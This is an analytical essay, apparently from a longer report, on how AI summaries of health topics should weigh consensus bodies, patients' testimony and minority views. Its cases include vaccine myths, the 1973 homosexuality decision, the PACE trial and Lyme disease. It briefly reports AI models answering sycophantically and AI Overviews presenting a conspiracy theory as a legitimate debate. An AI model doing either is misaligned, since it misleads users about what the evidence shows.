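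Existing tests of vaccine myths are reassuring but don't answer the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths. All three consistently rejected the myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer, though their answers were hard to read. The models all came out before November 2025, so they had learned mostly from text that agreed with the earlier page. The test also didn't give them an official page that supported a myth.

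Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, came closer. They asked four models how far they agreed with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, and then presented a counter-claim that each model had written against its own position. They credited it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO, with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. Some of the claims were clearly false, including one about vaccines and autism. The researchers measured how easily a model changed its mind:

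trust elasticity = points moved towards the counter-claim ÷ (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4. On clearly false claims, the models averaged between 0.02 and 0.26, which Qi and Lerman describe as near zero.

The averages look small because the formula divides each shift by up to 16. A model that moved one point in every condition would average about 0.27. Llama 3.3's average of 0.26 is therefore equivalent to moving almost a point each time, while Qwen3.5, at 0.02, hardly moved. Llama and Grok moved most on subjects such as genetically modified food and 5G when the source had high authority, but they didn't switch sides. A model might likewise respond to the CDC's page by becoming vaguer about vaccines instead of endorsing a link.

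A vague answer would also be a failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. Calling the science "complex and still debated" counts as clearly sycophantic, meaning that the answer goes along with a false belief instead of correcting it. The well-calibrated answer states the consensus and offers to explain it. By this standard, a model that followed the CDC's page would fail.

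Researchers could easily test this directly by asking the same questions with the old page, the new page and no CDC page among the search results, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many answers present the question as open. They could then add the American Academy of Pediatrics' page to see whether a second body's guidance corrects the error.

### The 1973 decision on homosexuality

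Comparing consensus bodies helps when one departs from the others, as the CDC's page did, but it helps less when they all make the same mistake. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. The WHO's classification of diseases did too. An AI summary of the official view in 1972 would have described gay readers as ill, and checking it against a second official source would not have revealed the mistake.

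There was already good evidence against this view. In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education, none of them in therapy. Experts who examined the men's psychological test results without knowing who was gay rated the two groups as similarly well adjusted, and couldn't reliably tell them apart. Psychiatrists who believed otherwise had relied heavily on patients who had sought their help or been sent by a court, a poor sample from which to judge gay people in general.

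Miller's conditions would also have raised doubts. Much of the evidence came from one kind of source, clinical work with patients. The profession also lacked the diversity that mattered most, because openly gay psychiatrists risked their careers. When the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke as a gay man at the association's 1972 meeting, he wore a mask and used the name Dr. H. Anonymous. The profession's agreement was therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of psychiatrists who agreed.

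It is easier in hindsight to tell which dissenters were right. In 1972 a reader could have found a dissenting study on many subjects, and most of the dissenters were probably wrong. A model that rejected official views whenever it found one good study against them would make more mistakes than it prevented. It could still have written, "The American Psychiatric Association currently classes homosexuality as a disorder, mainly on the basis of work with patients. A comparison of men outside therapy found no difference in adjustment." That would have reported the official view accurately without stating it as a fact about gay people, and "currently" would have left room for the classification to change, as it did in 1973.

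In December 1973, after several years of protests by gay activists and debate among psychiatrists, the association's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis. Opponents forced a referendum, and in 1974 about 58% of the members who voted supported the trustees. Critics have cited the vote ever since as proof that psychiatric diagnosis is just politics.

The association's vote was partly about what to count as a disorder. It would look odd if the only question were whether gay men are more disturbed than other men, because a majority can't decide that. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder should regularly cause distress or impair a person's general functioning. Research could show that many gay people had neither problem, but not that these were the right criteria. An organization has to choose its definitions somehow, and voting is a reasonable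 way to do it.

Political pressure came before both the 1973 decision and the 2025 edit, so it doesn't by itself show that a revision is wrong. The important difference is that good evidence supported the 1973 decision, whereas the CDC had no new evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

Consensus bodies also took a long time to agree again. The association kept some form of a narrower diagnosis, for people distressed by their orientation, until 1987, and the WHO kept homosexuality in its classification until 1990. For about 17 years, a summary that gave only one body's position would have misled its readers about expert opinion. Shorter disagreements still occur when one body revises its advice, as the British guideline institute NICE did in 2021 on exercise therapy for the disputed illness ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome).

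### What consensus can and can't settle

The argument for deference supports following a consensus body on factual questions within its expertise. Its conclusion goes further, because a body's "account" of a subject usually includes value judgments and a vocabulary as well. Entman's four parts of a frame help to separate these:

- **Cause.** This is usually a factual question. Whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a body that has reviewed the studies deserves a lot of weight.
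- **Remedy.** This is partly factual. A guideline panel can find out whether a training course changes how often autistic people start conversations. Whether they should have to start more conversations is a separate question.
- **Problem.** This is also mixed. Researchers can measure how well autistic and non-autistic people understand each other, but calling a difference a deficit involves a judgment about how people ought to communicate.
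- **Moral judgment.** Medical expertise gives a body no special authority to decide what is fair, though a doctor may know facts that bear on the answer.

Guideline panels constantly make value judgments, for example when they decide whether a drug's benefit justifies its side effects. They could hardly recommend anything without them. Many also consult patients, which gives their value judgments more legitimacy than a lone researcher's. But another panel that cared more about side effects could accept the same studies and reach a different recommendation. A summary should therefore name the panel when it reports a recommendation, even if it can state the underlying findings as facts.

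The American Psychiatric Association can decide what the DSM calls a condition, and its choice has practical consequences because schools and insurers often ask for a diagnosis. Someone who wants to know whether they might qualify for support needs the manual's criteria in close to their original wording. But not every summary about autism has to use "disorder" and "deficit" by default. A summary can report that the DSM defines autism by persistent deficits in social communication without using "deficit" everywhere else.

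In the invented set of ten texts, deference would therefore give the clinicians priority on diagnosis and on what the available treatments do. It would give them some say on the essayist's claim that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, because researchers can test that claim, and their results so far are mixed. It wouldn't give them priority on the complaint that only the autistic employee has to take a course, because a trial could show whether the course works but not whether that requirement is fair.

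## What lived experience is evidence for

The autistic adult in the invented texts knows, as the clinicians don't, what it is like to be the only person in the office who has to take a course. But the writer can't tell from being autistic what causes autism, or how well such courses work for most people. A fair summary has to give a personal account a lot of weight on some questions and little on others.

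### Epistemic injustice

The best-known argument for listening to people with lived experience comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. Fricker's example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury disbelieves a black defendant despite good evidence that he is telling the truth. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society has no shared concept for an experience, so the people who have it struggle to understand or explain it. Fricker describes an American woman in the 1970s who left her job because of a senior colleague's unwanted advances. Nobody around her yet used the term "sexual harassment", so when she applied for unemployment benefits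 she could give only "personal reasons" for leaving, and her claim failed.

Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied both ideas to patients in 2014. They argued that clinicians may see ill people as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable" (quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*) and therefore discount what patients say. Illness is also hard to put into words. In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), Kidd and Carel trace the problem to stereotypes and to the way modern healthcare works.

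An injustice occurs only if the listener gives the speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves, and the theory doesn't specify how much that is. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that doctors need generalizations about patients to diagnose them, and that many of these generalizations are justified. A doctor who accepts a patient's description of the pain but doubts the patient's explanation of its cause may be doing nothing wrong.

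A summary can have similar effects even if nobody involved is prejudiced. If a model gives more weight to an institution's account of how a treatment feels than to a patient's, it gives the patient too little credibility. If it reduces the essayist's point about mutual misreading to "communication difficulties", it removes the concept the essayist needed to make the point.

### What testimony can support

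How much a personal account can support depends on the question:

| Question | Strength of personal accounts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does the condition or treatment feel like? | Strong | Nobody else can observe it directly |
| Which outcomes matter? | Strong | The answer depends on the person's own priorities |
| Which names offend? | Strong | The person is reporting their own reaction |
| Did the treatment make me worse? | Moderate | Timing is a clue, but illnesses also change by themselves |
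| How common is this? | Weak | People who speak up are not a random sample |
| Does the treatment help on average? | Weak | There is no comparison group |
| What causes the condition? | Weak | Nobody can feel a gene or a bacterium |

Researchers sometimes neglect even the questions on which personal accounts are strong evidence. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviewed studies of robots for autistic people. Earlier work had found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9% of the reviewed studies used such robots. Nearly a fifth didn't include autistic people's perspectives at any stage.

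The moderate row covers evidence of widely varying strength. Someone who gets a rash every time they take a drug has fairly good evidence that the drug causes it, because each dose repeats the test. The evidence is much weaker when someone has therapy in the spring, relapses in the autumn, and concludes that the therapy caused the relapse.

Many people look for accounts like these. In May 2026, KFF polled 2,480 American adults, including 1,486 who used social media for health information at least occasionally. Of those users, 76% said one reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences, and 36% called it a major reason. Nearly as many, 73%, said they wanted immediate information or support, and 35% called that a major reason. Only 17% gave the lack of a regular provider, or the cost of seeing one, as a major reason.

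The question was about social media, so the answers don't show that people want the same thing from AI. But according to KFF, about as many adults use AI for health information at least monthly (29%) as use social media (31%). If people start reading AI summaries instead of forums, a summary that lists only symptoms and treatments will leave out something that many of them wanted.

### The PACE trial

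Exercise therapy for ME/CFS is a good test of these distinctions, because patients disagreed with many clinicians about it for years and an official body eventually changed its advice. ME/CFS is a long-term illness with no known cause and no diagnostic test. Its most distinctive symptom is post-exertional malaise, which NICE's *Box 1 Severity of ME/CFS* describes as a worsening of symptoms after activity that may be very slight. The worsening typically starts 12 to 48 hours after the activity and can last for weeks. Some people with the illness still work, while the most severely affected are in bed all day.

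Graded exercise therapy starts with an amount of activity the patient can manage and increases it in steps. The theory behind it is that patients have lost fitness through inactivity and then avoid exertion because it feels bad, which keeps them unfit.

PACE, the largest trial of the therapy, gave 641 British adults with mild to moderate illness access to specialist doctors. One group received nothing else, and each of the others also received graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking therapy that addressed fears about activity), or adaptive pacing, which meant keeping activity within a limit. According to *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, the researchers added pacing because members of a patient charity had said in surveys that it was the most helpful approach.

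In 2011, the researchers reported that 61% of the exercise group had improved after a year, compared with 45% of those who saw only the doctors. Two years later, they reported recovery rates of 22% and 7%. But they had changed their definitions of both improvement and recovery since publishing the trial's plan in 2007. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) used data released under a freedom of information request to apply the original definitions as closely as they could. By those definitions, 21% improved with exercise and 10% without it. Recovery was rare in every group, and the rates did not differ significantly.

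One part of the revised definition of recovery is hard to defend. Patients had to score 65 or less on a 100-point scale of physical function to join the trial, but a score of 60 or more met the definition's threshold for physical function. A patient's score could therefore fall during the trial and still meet the threshold, although recovery also required meeting other criteria.

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, replied for the trial's researchers that they had changed only the scoring, before analysing the data and with the approval of the trial's oversight committees. They also argued that exercise did better than medical care alone under either definition. That is true of improvement, though the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 11. Whether the smaller gap is statistically significant depends on how strictly one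 corrects for multiple comparisons, which the two sides also dispute.

Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) explain in *Response* that the trial's researchers treat a protocol as a preliminary plan, while the critics treat it as a contract. The critics have the better argument, since the point of publishing a definition in advance is to stop anyone from choosing a more flattering one later.

The trial's two main outcomes were the patients' own ratings of fatigue and physical function, and patients knew which treatment they were getting. The objective measures were less encouraging. The exercise group walked 10% to 12% farther in six minutes, but nearly a third didn't complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues found no significant effect on fitness, benefit claims or days lost from work.

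Sharpe and colleagues reply that hopeful reporting can't easily explain the results, because patients found pacing about as credible as exercise before treatment, yet pacing did worse. This is a good point, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since the exercise and talking therapies encouraged patients to stop seeing their symptoms as signs of disease, which could have changed how they rated the same symptoms.

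The evidence for exercise also came from patients describing how they felt. The trial added a comparison group, which individual accounts lack.

### Patients' reports of harm

In some studies, patients described getting worse after every exercise session, and others described a longer decline when they tried to keep going. *NICE guideline on ME/CFS*, a 2024 defence of the British guideline by Barry, Kelley and colleagues, cites one study in which up to 74% of patients reported harm after graded exercise.

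The trials suggest a much lower figure. In *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, White, Abbey and colleagues (2023) cite a combined analysis of ten trials. Patients given graded exercise were no more likely than others to withdraw from treatment or to rate their health as worse. However, more of them dropped out of follow-up (11% versus 7%). In PACE, 8% of the exercise group had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission, compared with 4% of those who saw only the doctors. The difference is about six people, and not every hospital admission is related to treatment.

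A survey can greatly exaggerate harm even if every respondent is honest. Suppose 1,000 people have a therapy that does nothing, and 300 of them get worse for other reasons. If 60% of those 300 answer a survey but only 20% of the other 700 do, 180 of the 320 respondents will report getting worse. That is 56% of respondents, although only 30% of all patients got worse and the therapy caused none of it.

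Trials can also underestimate harm. PACE didn't include severely ill patients, and its entry criteria didn't require post-exertional malaise, the symptom that makes exercise risky. A 2022 review listed in White and colleagues' table found that trials had reported harms poorly. Patients may also have reported more harm than the trials did because therapists outside the trials pushed them too fast, as Sharpe and colleagues suggest. If so, the patients' reports and the trial results are both correct, because the trials tested a gentler treatment than those patients received.

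The 74% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often exercise harms people, but the accounts are better evidence that it harms some people, particularly when they describe getting worse after each session rather than just once.

### The 2021 guideline and its critics

NICE had recommended graded exercise for mild and moderate ME/CFS since 2007, but a 2020 draft guideline reversed this. According to *Turning a Corner in ME/CFS Research*, NICE halted publication of the final version in August 2021, just before it was due, after objections from within the medical establishment. It published the guideline that October, after three clinicians had resigned from the committee.

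The guideline, as quoted in the ME Association's *Incorporating physical activity and exercise*, tells clinicians not to offer any programme with "fixed incremental increases" in activity. Patients who want to try an exercise programme can still do so with a specialist physiotherapist, starting below their usual level and adjusting up or down. NICE's *Rationale and impact* bases the supervision requirement on the harms that patients reported and the committee's own experience. It also notes that patients often met professionals who didn't believe the illness was real, which is close to Carel and Kidd's description of testimonial injustice.

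White and colleagues, about 50 clinicians and researchers, accused the committee of departing from normal scientific standards. Barry and Finlay, who had chaired and vice-chaired the committee, were among those who replied. Four of the disputes matter most for a summary.

NICE marked down trials that hadn't required participants to have post-exertional malaise. White and colleagues object that this downgraded nearly thirty years of research, and that about 85% of participants in eight CBT trials had the symptom. Barry and colleagues answer that NICE still counted the older trials, but with less certainty, because broad criteria can include people who are tired for other reasons.

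NICE used each trial's latest results. In PACE, the groups no longer differed after about two and a half years. White and colleagues note that 44% of participants had received further therapy by then, so the original comparison no longer meant much. Wilshire and colleagues had looked only at patients without extra therapy and found almost identical average function scores, 62.5 with exercise and 62.6 without. But patients who were recovering by themselves had less reason to seek more treatment, so the long-term effect remains unclear.

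White and colleagues could find no trial of graded exercise that used fixed increases, and they quote PACE's advice to wait until a level "feels OK" before adding more. Barry and colleagues quote the therapists' manual, which suggests adding 20% to the duration and tells patients that "hurt does not equal harm". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the size of an increase can be fixed while its timing is flexible. The real disagreement is about what to do when symptoms get worse. PACE generally had patients hold their level, whereas NICE would let them reduce it.

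One question is whether NICE applied the same standard to its own recommendation of energy management, which means staying within one's limits. White and colleagues point out that pacing did no better than medical care alone in PACE. Barry and colleagues concede that evidence for energy management is lacking, but say there is no sign that it causes harm. It is reasonable to require less evidence for a lower-risk approach, as long as nobody presents it as proven.

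Checking for interests doesn't settle the dispute, because people on each side have them. White helped run PACE and has consulted for an insurer, Barry and Finlay led the committee they were defending, and Kindlon belongs to a patient association. NICE's decision seems defensible as a cautious response to a modest benefit and a poorly measured risk, but it doesn't prove that the patients' surveys measured the risk correctly.

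### A fair summary in 2015 and today

In 2015, NICE still recommended graded exercise, and the reanalysis of PACE hadn't appeared. But an American review that year had already found benefit for some patients and insufficient evidence on harms, as White and colleagues' table records. A fair summary could have read:

"NICE recommends graded exercise therapy for mild or moderate chronic fatigue syndrome. In trials, patients who received it rated their fatigue and function as somewhat better on average, though they knew which treatment they were getting. Trials have not measured harm well, and many patients say exercise made them worse."

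A summary that simply followed NICE would have left out the last sentence. One that followed the patient surveys might have called the treatment harmful for most people, which nobody had shown. Today, a fair summary would be different:

Since 2021, NICE has advised against exercise programmes with fixed increases for ME/CFS, citing patients' reports of harm and weak evidence of benefit. Many clinicians, including some who ran the trials, dispute this and say the therapy helps modestly without extra harm. Nobody has reliably measured how often it makes people worse. NICE suggests staying within one's energy limits, but there is little trial evidence for that either.

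NICE's 2007 guideline used "CFS/ME", as White and colleagues still do, while the 2021 guideline uses "ME/CFS". A model that copies either order from its sources may appear to take a side, even if its summary doesn't mention exercise.

### Chronic Lyme disease

Chronic Lyme disease is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by ME/CFS, that patients are usually ahead of their doctors. Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and a few weeks of antibiotics usually cure it. Some people still have fatigue, pain or trouble concentrating long afterwards. Others are diagnosed with "chronic Lyme" without good evidence that they ever had the infection.

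Many of these patients believe that the bacteria are still there and that they need months or years of antibiotics. A smaller medical society, the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, supports longer treatment for some of them. The main specialist society, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, advises against more antibiotics when there is no objective sign of continuing infection.

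The best evidence on whether long courses of antibiotics relieve lasting Lyme symptoms comes from trials in which patients didn't know whether they were taking antibiotics or a placebo. In a 2001 trial led by Mark Klempner, patients with lasting symptoms took antibiotics or a placebo for 90 days. Among those with a positive blood test for Lyme, 37% improved on antibiotics and 40% on the placebo. A Dutch trial of 280 patients, published in 2016, also found no benefit from longer treatment. A smaller trial in 2003 found less fatigue after intravenous antibiotics, but no improvement in thinking speed. Long courses can cause serious harm, including bloodstream infections from intravenous lines.

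Every patient who improved on antibiotics in Klempner's trial could truthfully write, "I took antibiotics for three months and got better." If a model summarized a forum full of such posts, its summary would probably present the treatment as effective. The posts would be accurate about the order of events, but they couldn't show what caused the improvement, because patients who improved on the placebo would have had much the same story.

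ME/CFS patients were mainly reporting that they got worse after exertion, which they could observe. Patients who say that Lyme infection persists after treatment are making a claim about bacteria, which nobody can feel. The trials of further antibiotics don't prove that no bacteria survive, but they count heavily against the treatment. A fair summary would accept the symptoms without adopting the explanation: "Some people have disabling symptoms long after treatment for Lyme disease, and researchers don't fully understand why. Many patients believe that the infection persists, but most trials have found no benefit from further antibiotics, which can be dangerous."

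### Who speaks for a group

People who post about a condition may differ greatly from those who don't. Someone who recovers has little reason to stay on a patient forum, and someone who is very ill may be unable to post. White and colleagues want any new NICE panel to include recovered patients as well as those who are still unwell. This is a sensible precaution, whatever one thinks of their other arguments.

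Some people also post for money. *What Do Health and Wellness Influencers Post About?* (Yam, 2026) reports that 38% of these influencers' posts promote a product or service. Most patients aren't influencers, but a system that looks for popular personal accounts may well find influencers first.

In autism, the people who speak most publicly can't speak for everyone. Autistic self-advocates, who campaign on their own behalf, often object to cures and to treatments that aim to make them seem less autistic. Some parents of children who need constant care say this view leaves their families out. They have a point that autistic people who need such care are less likely to publish essays. A 2023 study by CDC researchers and others estimated that about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States had "profound autism", meaning they spoke few or no words or had an IQ below 50.

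Neither parents nor autistic adults can fully speak for those children. A parent knows firsthand what caring for the child is like, and knows the child's habits better than any stranger, but has to infer what the child feels. An autistic adult may recognise a reaction to noise that the parent has misread, but is also inferring. A summary should say who is speaking and about whom. "Autistic people oppose a cure" and "families want a cure" both attribute some people's views to a whole group.

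### "Autistic person" or "person with autism"

Preferred wording is easier to study, because researchers can ask people about it in a survey. "Autistic person" is identity-first language, and "person with autism" is person-first language, which many professionals learned to use as a mark of respect. In a 2023 American survey by Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, 87% of the autistic adults preferred identity-first language, while professionals were more likely to favour person-first language. In a British survey by Kenny and colleagues, published in 2016, most autistic adults endorsed "autistic", and about half of the professionals endorsed "person with autism".

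The preference doesn't hold everywhere. When Buijsman and colleagues surveyed 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands, 68% preferred person-first language in Dutch, as did an even larger majority of parents. A model that applied the American result to a Dutch summary would therefore go against most respondents' preference. These surveys also underrepresent people with profound autism, because they relied on volunteers who could fill in a questionnaire.

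"Autistic people" is still a sensible default in English, because the surveys measure what a writer needs to know and no medical fact depends on the choice. But the 87% figure means that about one person in eight prefers something else. A summary about a particular person who writes "I have autism" should keep that wording.

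## Representing disagreement without false balance

Knowing what each kind of source is evidence for doesn't settle how much room each view should get in a summary. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued about this for more than twenty years, and their rules are a useful place to start.

### Due weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to give each significant view space in proportion to its support in reliable published sources, regardless of how popular it is with the public or with editors. This principle is called due weight. A majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent supporters the article can name. A view held by very few people usually gets no space except in an article about that view. Editors state uncontested facts directly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

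Medical claims have stricter sourcing rules. Editors prefer systematic reviews, guidelines from national or international expert bodies, and textbooks, and they generally avoid basing a medical claim on a single study or newspaper story. The ordinary rules apply to claims about a condition's history, law or ethics.

By these rules, none of the ten invented texts on autism would be a good source for a medical claim, because none is a review, guideline or textbook. But due weight depends on the support for each view, whereas proportional coverage would only count the texts. The clinicians' view has the support of diagnostic manuals and guidelines. The essayist's view that misunderstanding is mutual also has published support, from Milton's paper and some of the later research, so it deserves some space even though the essay alone would show only what one writer thinks.

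Due weight works badly for people who have little access to publishing. If members of a group rarely write journal articles and journalists rarely quote them, the published sources will make it look as if the group has little to say.

### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two views as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (Northwestern University, 2022) gives climate change and COVID-19 as examples. The claim that vaccines cause autism is another. In experiments by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues, some people read a news article that reported only the scientific consensus on vaccines, while others read a version that also included claims of a link to autism. The second group thought experts were more divided and less certain.

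Those readers had only the article, so their inference was reasonable. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, made the task easier by telling everyone how many experts were on each side. In one experiment, 393 people in the United States each read a statement about economics and the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

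The comments made participants perceive less agreement on statements that nearly all the economists accepted. They also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On statements that divided the panel, such as whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, the comments had little effect on perceived agreement.

Koehler's experiments with film reviews had smaller effects. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score. Those who also read the most positive and most negative reviews scored acclaimed films about two to five points lower, out of 100, than those who saw only the counts. A third group saw the counts and read two typical reviews, and its ability to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones didn't differ reliably from that of either of the other groups. Part of the effect may come from reading any quotations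 at all, and the economics experiment had no comparable group. But when Koehler asked how much the critics agreed, people who had read opposing reviews perceived less agreement than both other groups.

A summary that quotes each side and then adds "most experts reject this" may still mislead. Koehler cites earlier research in which such vague statements didn't fully undo the effect of quoting both sides. But they are better than nothing. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which emphasizing the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

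None of these experiments used AI summaries, and Koehler didn't test scientific topics. But the AI Overviews used much the same format when they presented a conspiracy theory about 15-minute cities as one side of a legitimate debate. Always including both sides also rewards people who manufacture a second side. A company with a clearly harmful product has a good reason to pay for a dissenting expert if it knows that summaries will always mention the dissent.

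### Three kinds of pluralism

Leaving out every minority view would prevent false balance, but it would also leave out reasonable views. AI researchers study how models handle a range of views under the name pluralism. In a 2024 position paper, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

- Overton pluralism: a single answer includes the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate.
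- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: over many answers, the model gives each view about as often as people in some population hold it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the Overton, steerable and distributional approaches with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton answer sets out all three positions. If a user tells a steerable model to prioritize people with limited mobility, it explains and follows that priority. A distributional model supports a broad expansion in about half of its answers, an expansion with exemptions in 30%, and no change in 20%.

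A single summary can meet the Overton standard, and the steerable standard if the user has named a perspective, but not the distributional standard, which applies to a set of answers. Even if the ten autism texts were a fair sample of opinion, giving one user in ten the essayist's account and the rest something else wouldn't help users. A summary can report the spread of opinion in words, as in "about half of residents want a broad expansion", but only if someone has surveyed the relevant population.

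The Overton standard depends heavily on which views count as reasonable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sorensen and colleagues' definition, in which a reasonable answer has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or is one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Popular agreement is a bad test for factual claims. If enough people believed that vaccines cause autism, this definition would count the belief as reasonable, and including it on equal terms would be false balance. Popular agreement is a much better reason to include a view about values, such as who should adapt to whom at work.

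### How many views models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism by asking 1,208 Americans whether models' answers represented them. There were 60 questions, some on politics and others on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions. They wrote their own view, rated answers from eight models, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective:

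score = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, which about two-thirds of participants held, and the other seven models covered none.

A good summary of a six-way dispute could score badly. A participant might find their view stated accurately in one sentence out of six and still give the answer a 3 because most of it represents other people. A score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that the answers left out 61% of reasonable opinions. Some viewpoints were also held by very few people. About 60 people answered each question, yet the researchers found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers. On universal basic income, the published figures imply that one "viewpoint" belonged to a single person.

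Neglect of minorities can't fully explain the low scores. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by the number of people who held them, the average rose only to 0.48. A model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later added GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but tested them only on the 15 political questions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models. These scores are very rough. The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between human and automated rankings, but each comparison used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. If all eight original models are ranked by predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks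 first in the predictions but seventh in the human ratings.

The same paper compares its scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models this could easily be chance. A centrist answer could still plausibly look neutral while leaving most views out.

Models can also cover fewer opinions once a user has stated a belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compared models' answers with comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads. The models were also bad at judging which opinions were popular, so a phrase like "most people think" needs a source. One peer reviewer objected that most of the study treated rare and common opinions alike.

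A model could raise its coverage score by listing every view it can generate, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. If people support four views and an answer lists those four plus four invented ones, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 50%. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a discussion and misread concessions. For example, a model could count Milton as a supporter of the deficit view because he concedes that autistic people often lack insight into how others think.

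Covering views across many answers is also very different from covering them in one, and someone who asks for a summary usually reads only one. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5, prompted with different personas, covered 98% of the topics in people's book reviews, but only across a whole set of generated reviews.

Wu and Bodhwani's review found no eligible study that compared Overton pluralism across countries or measured it for particular social groups. It therefore seems to be an open question how well models cover the views autistic people consider reasonable.

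### Four designs for a summary

The simplest design reports only the consensus. This works well for the question of whether vaccines cause autism. If even one dissenting comment can make experts seem more divided than they are, leaving it out is safest. The design fails when the consensus is weak or covers only part of the subject. In 2015, a summary designed this way would have recommended graded exercise for ME/CFS without mentioning that many patients said it made them worse.

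Another design is to state the consensus first, then name the dissenters and indicate how much support they have. This is close to Wikipedia's rule. Many readers have already heard the dissenting view, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and a summary that ignores it doesn't help them judge it. But the design works poorly for disagreements about values. "Clinicians recommend social-skills training, but one autistic writer disagrees" makes the writer's complaint sound like a minority opinion about whether training works, when the complaint is that only autistic people have to take it.

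Parallel attributed accounts present each group's position briefly and separately, and leave the reader to compare them. There is a good democratic argument for this. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarize and cluster contributions to public debates without drawing conclusions on people's behalf. Parallel accounts also preserve the essay's whole frame (its problem, cause and remedy) instead of reducing it to an objection to the clinicians' frame.

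On vaccines, though, parallel accounts would be false balance, because the reader would see two similar paragraphs when only one has good evidence behind it. Like equal coverage, parallel accounts also have the weakness that splitting one group into two gives its view more space.

In the remaining design, the AI asks the user what the summary is for. A parent applying for school support may need the diagnostic criteria, while a manager planning staff training may learn more from the essay. No fixed 100-word summary can serve both well. Asking adds a step, which isn't practical for a summary that appears automatically above search results.

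Asking can also go wrong if the user answers with a belief. Mundada and colleagues' results suggest that the model would then cover fewer views, and Enríquez and colleagues note that users may prefer validation to challenge. Someone who wants to show that a vaccine caused their child's autism shouldn't get a summary that leaves out the evidence against that claim. It is safer to ask about the user's task than about their opinions, and to let the answer change the summary's order and detail but not its facts.

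### Facts, values and words

A summary doesn't have to use the same design throughout. Sorting its claims makes it easier to choose:

| Type of claim | Example from the ten texts | What should determine its weight | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Social-skills training helps | The quality of the evidence | Consensus, with any well-supported dissent |
| Evaluative | It is unfair that only one side has to adapt | Whether people affected by the question seriously hold the view, and their reasons | Parallel attributed accounts |
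| Verbal | "Deficit", "autistic person" | Accuracy and the preferences of the people described | A sensible default, with disputed terms in attributed quotations |

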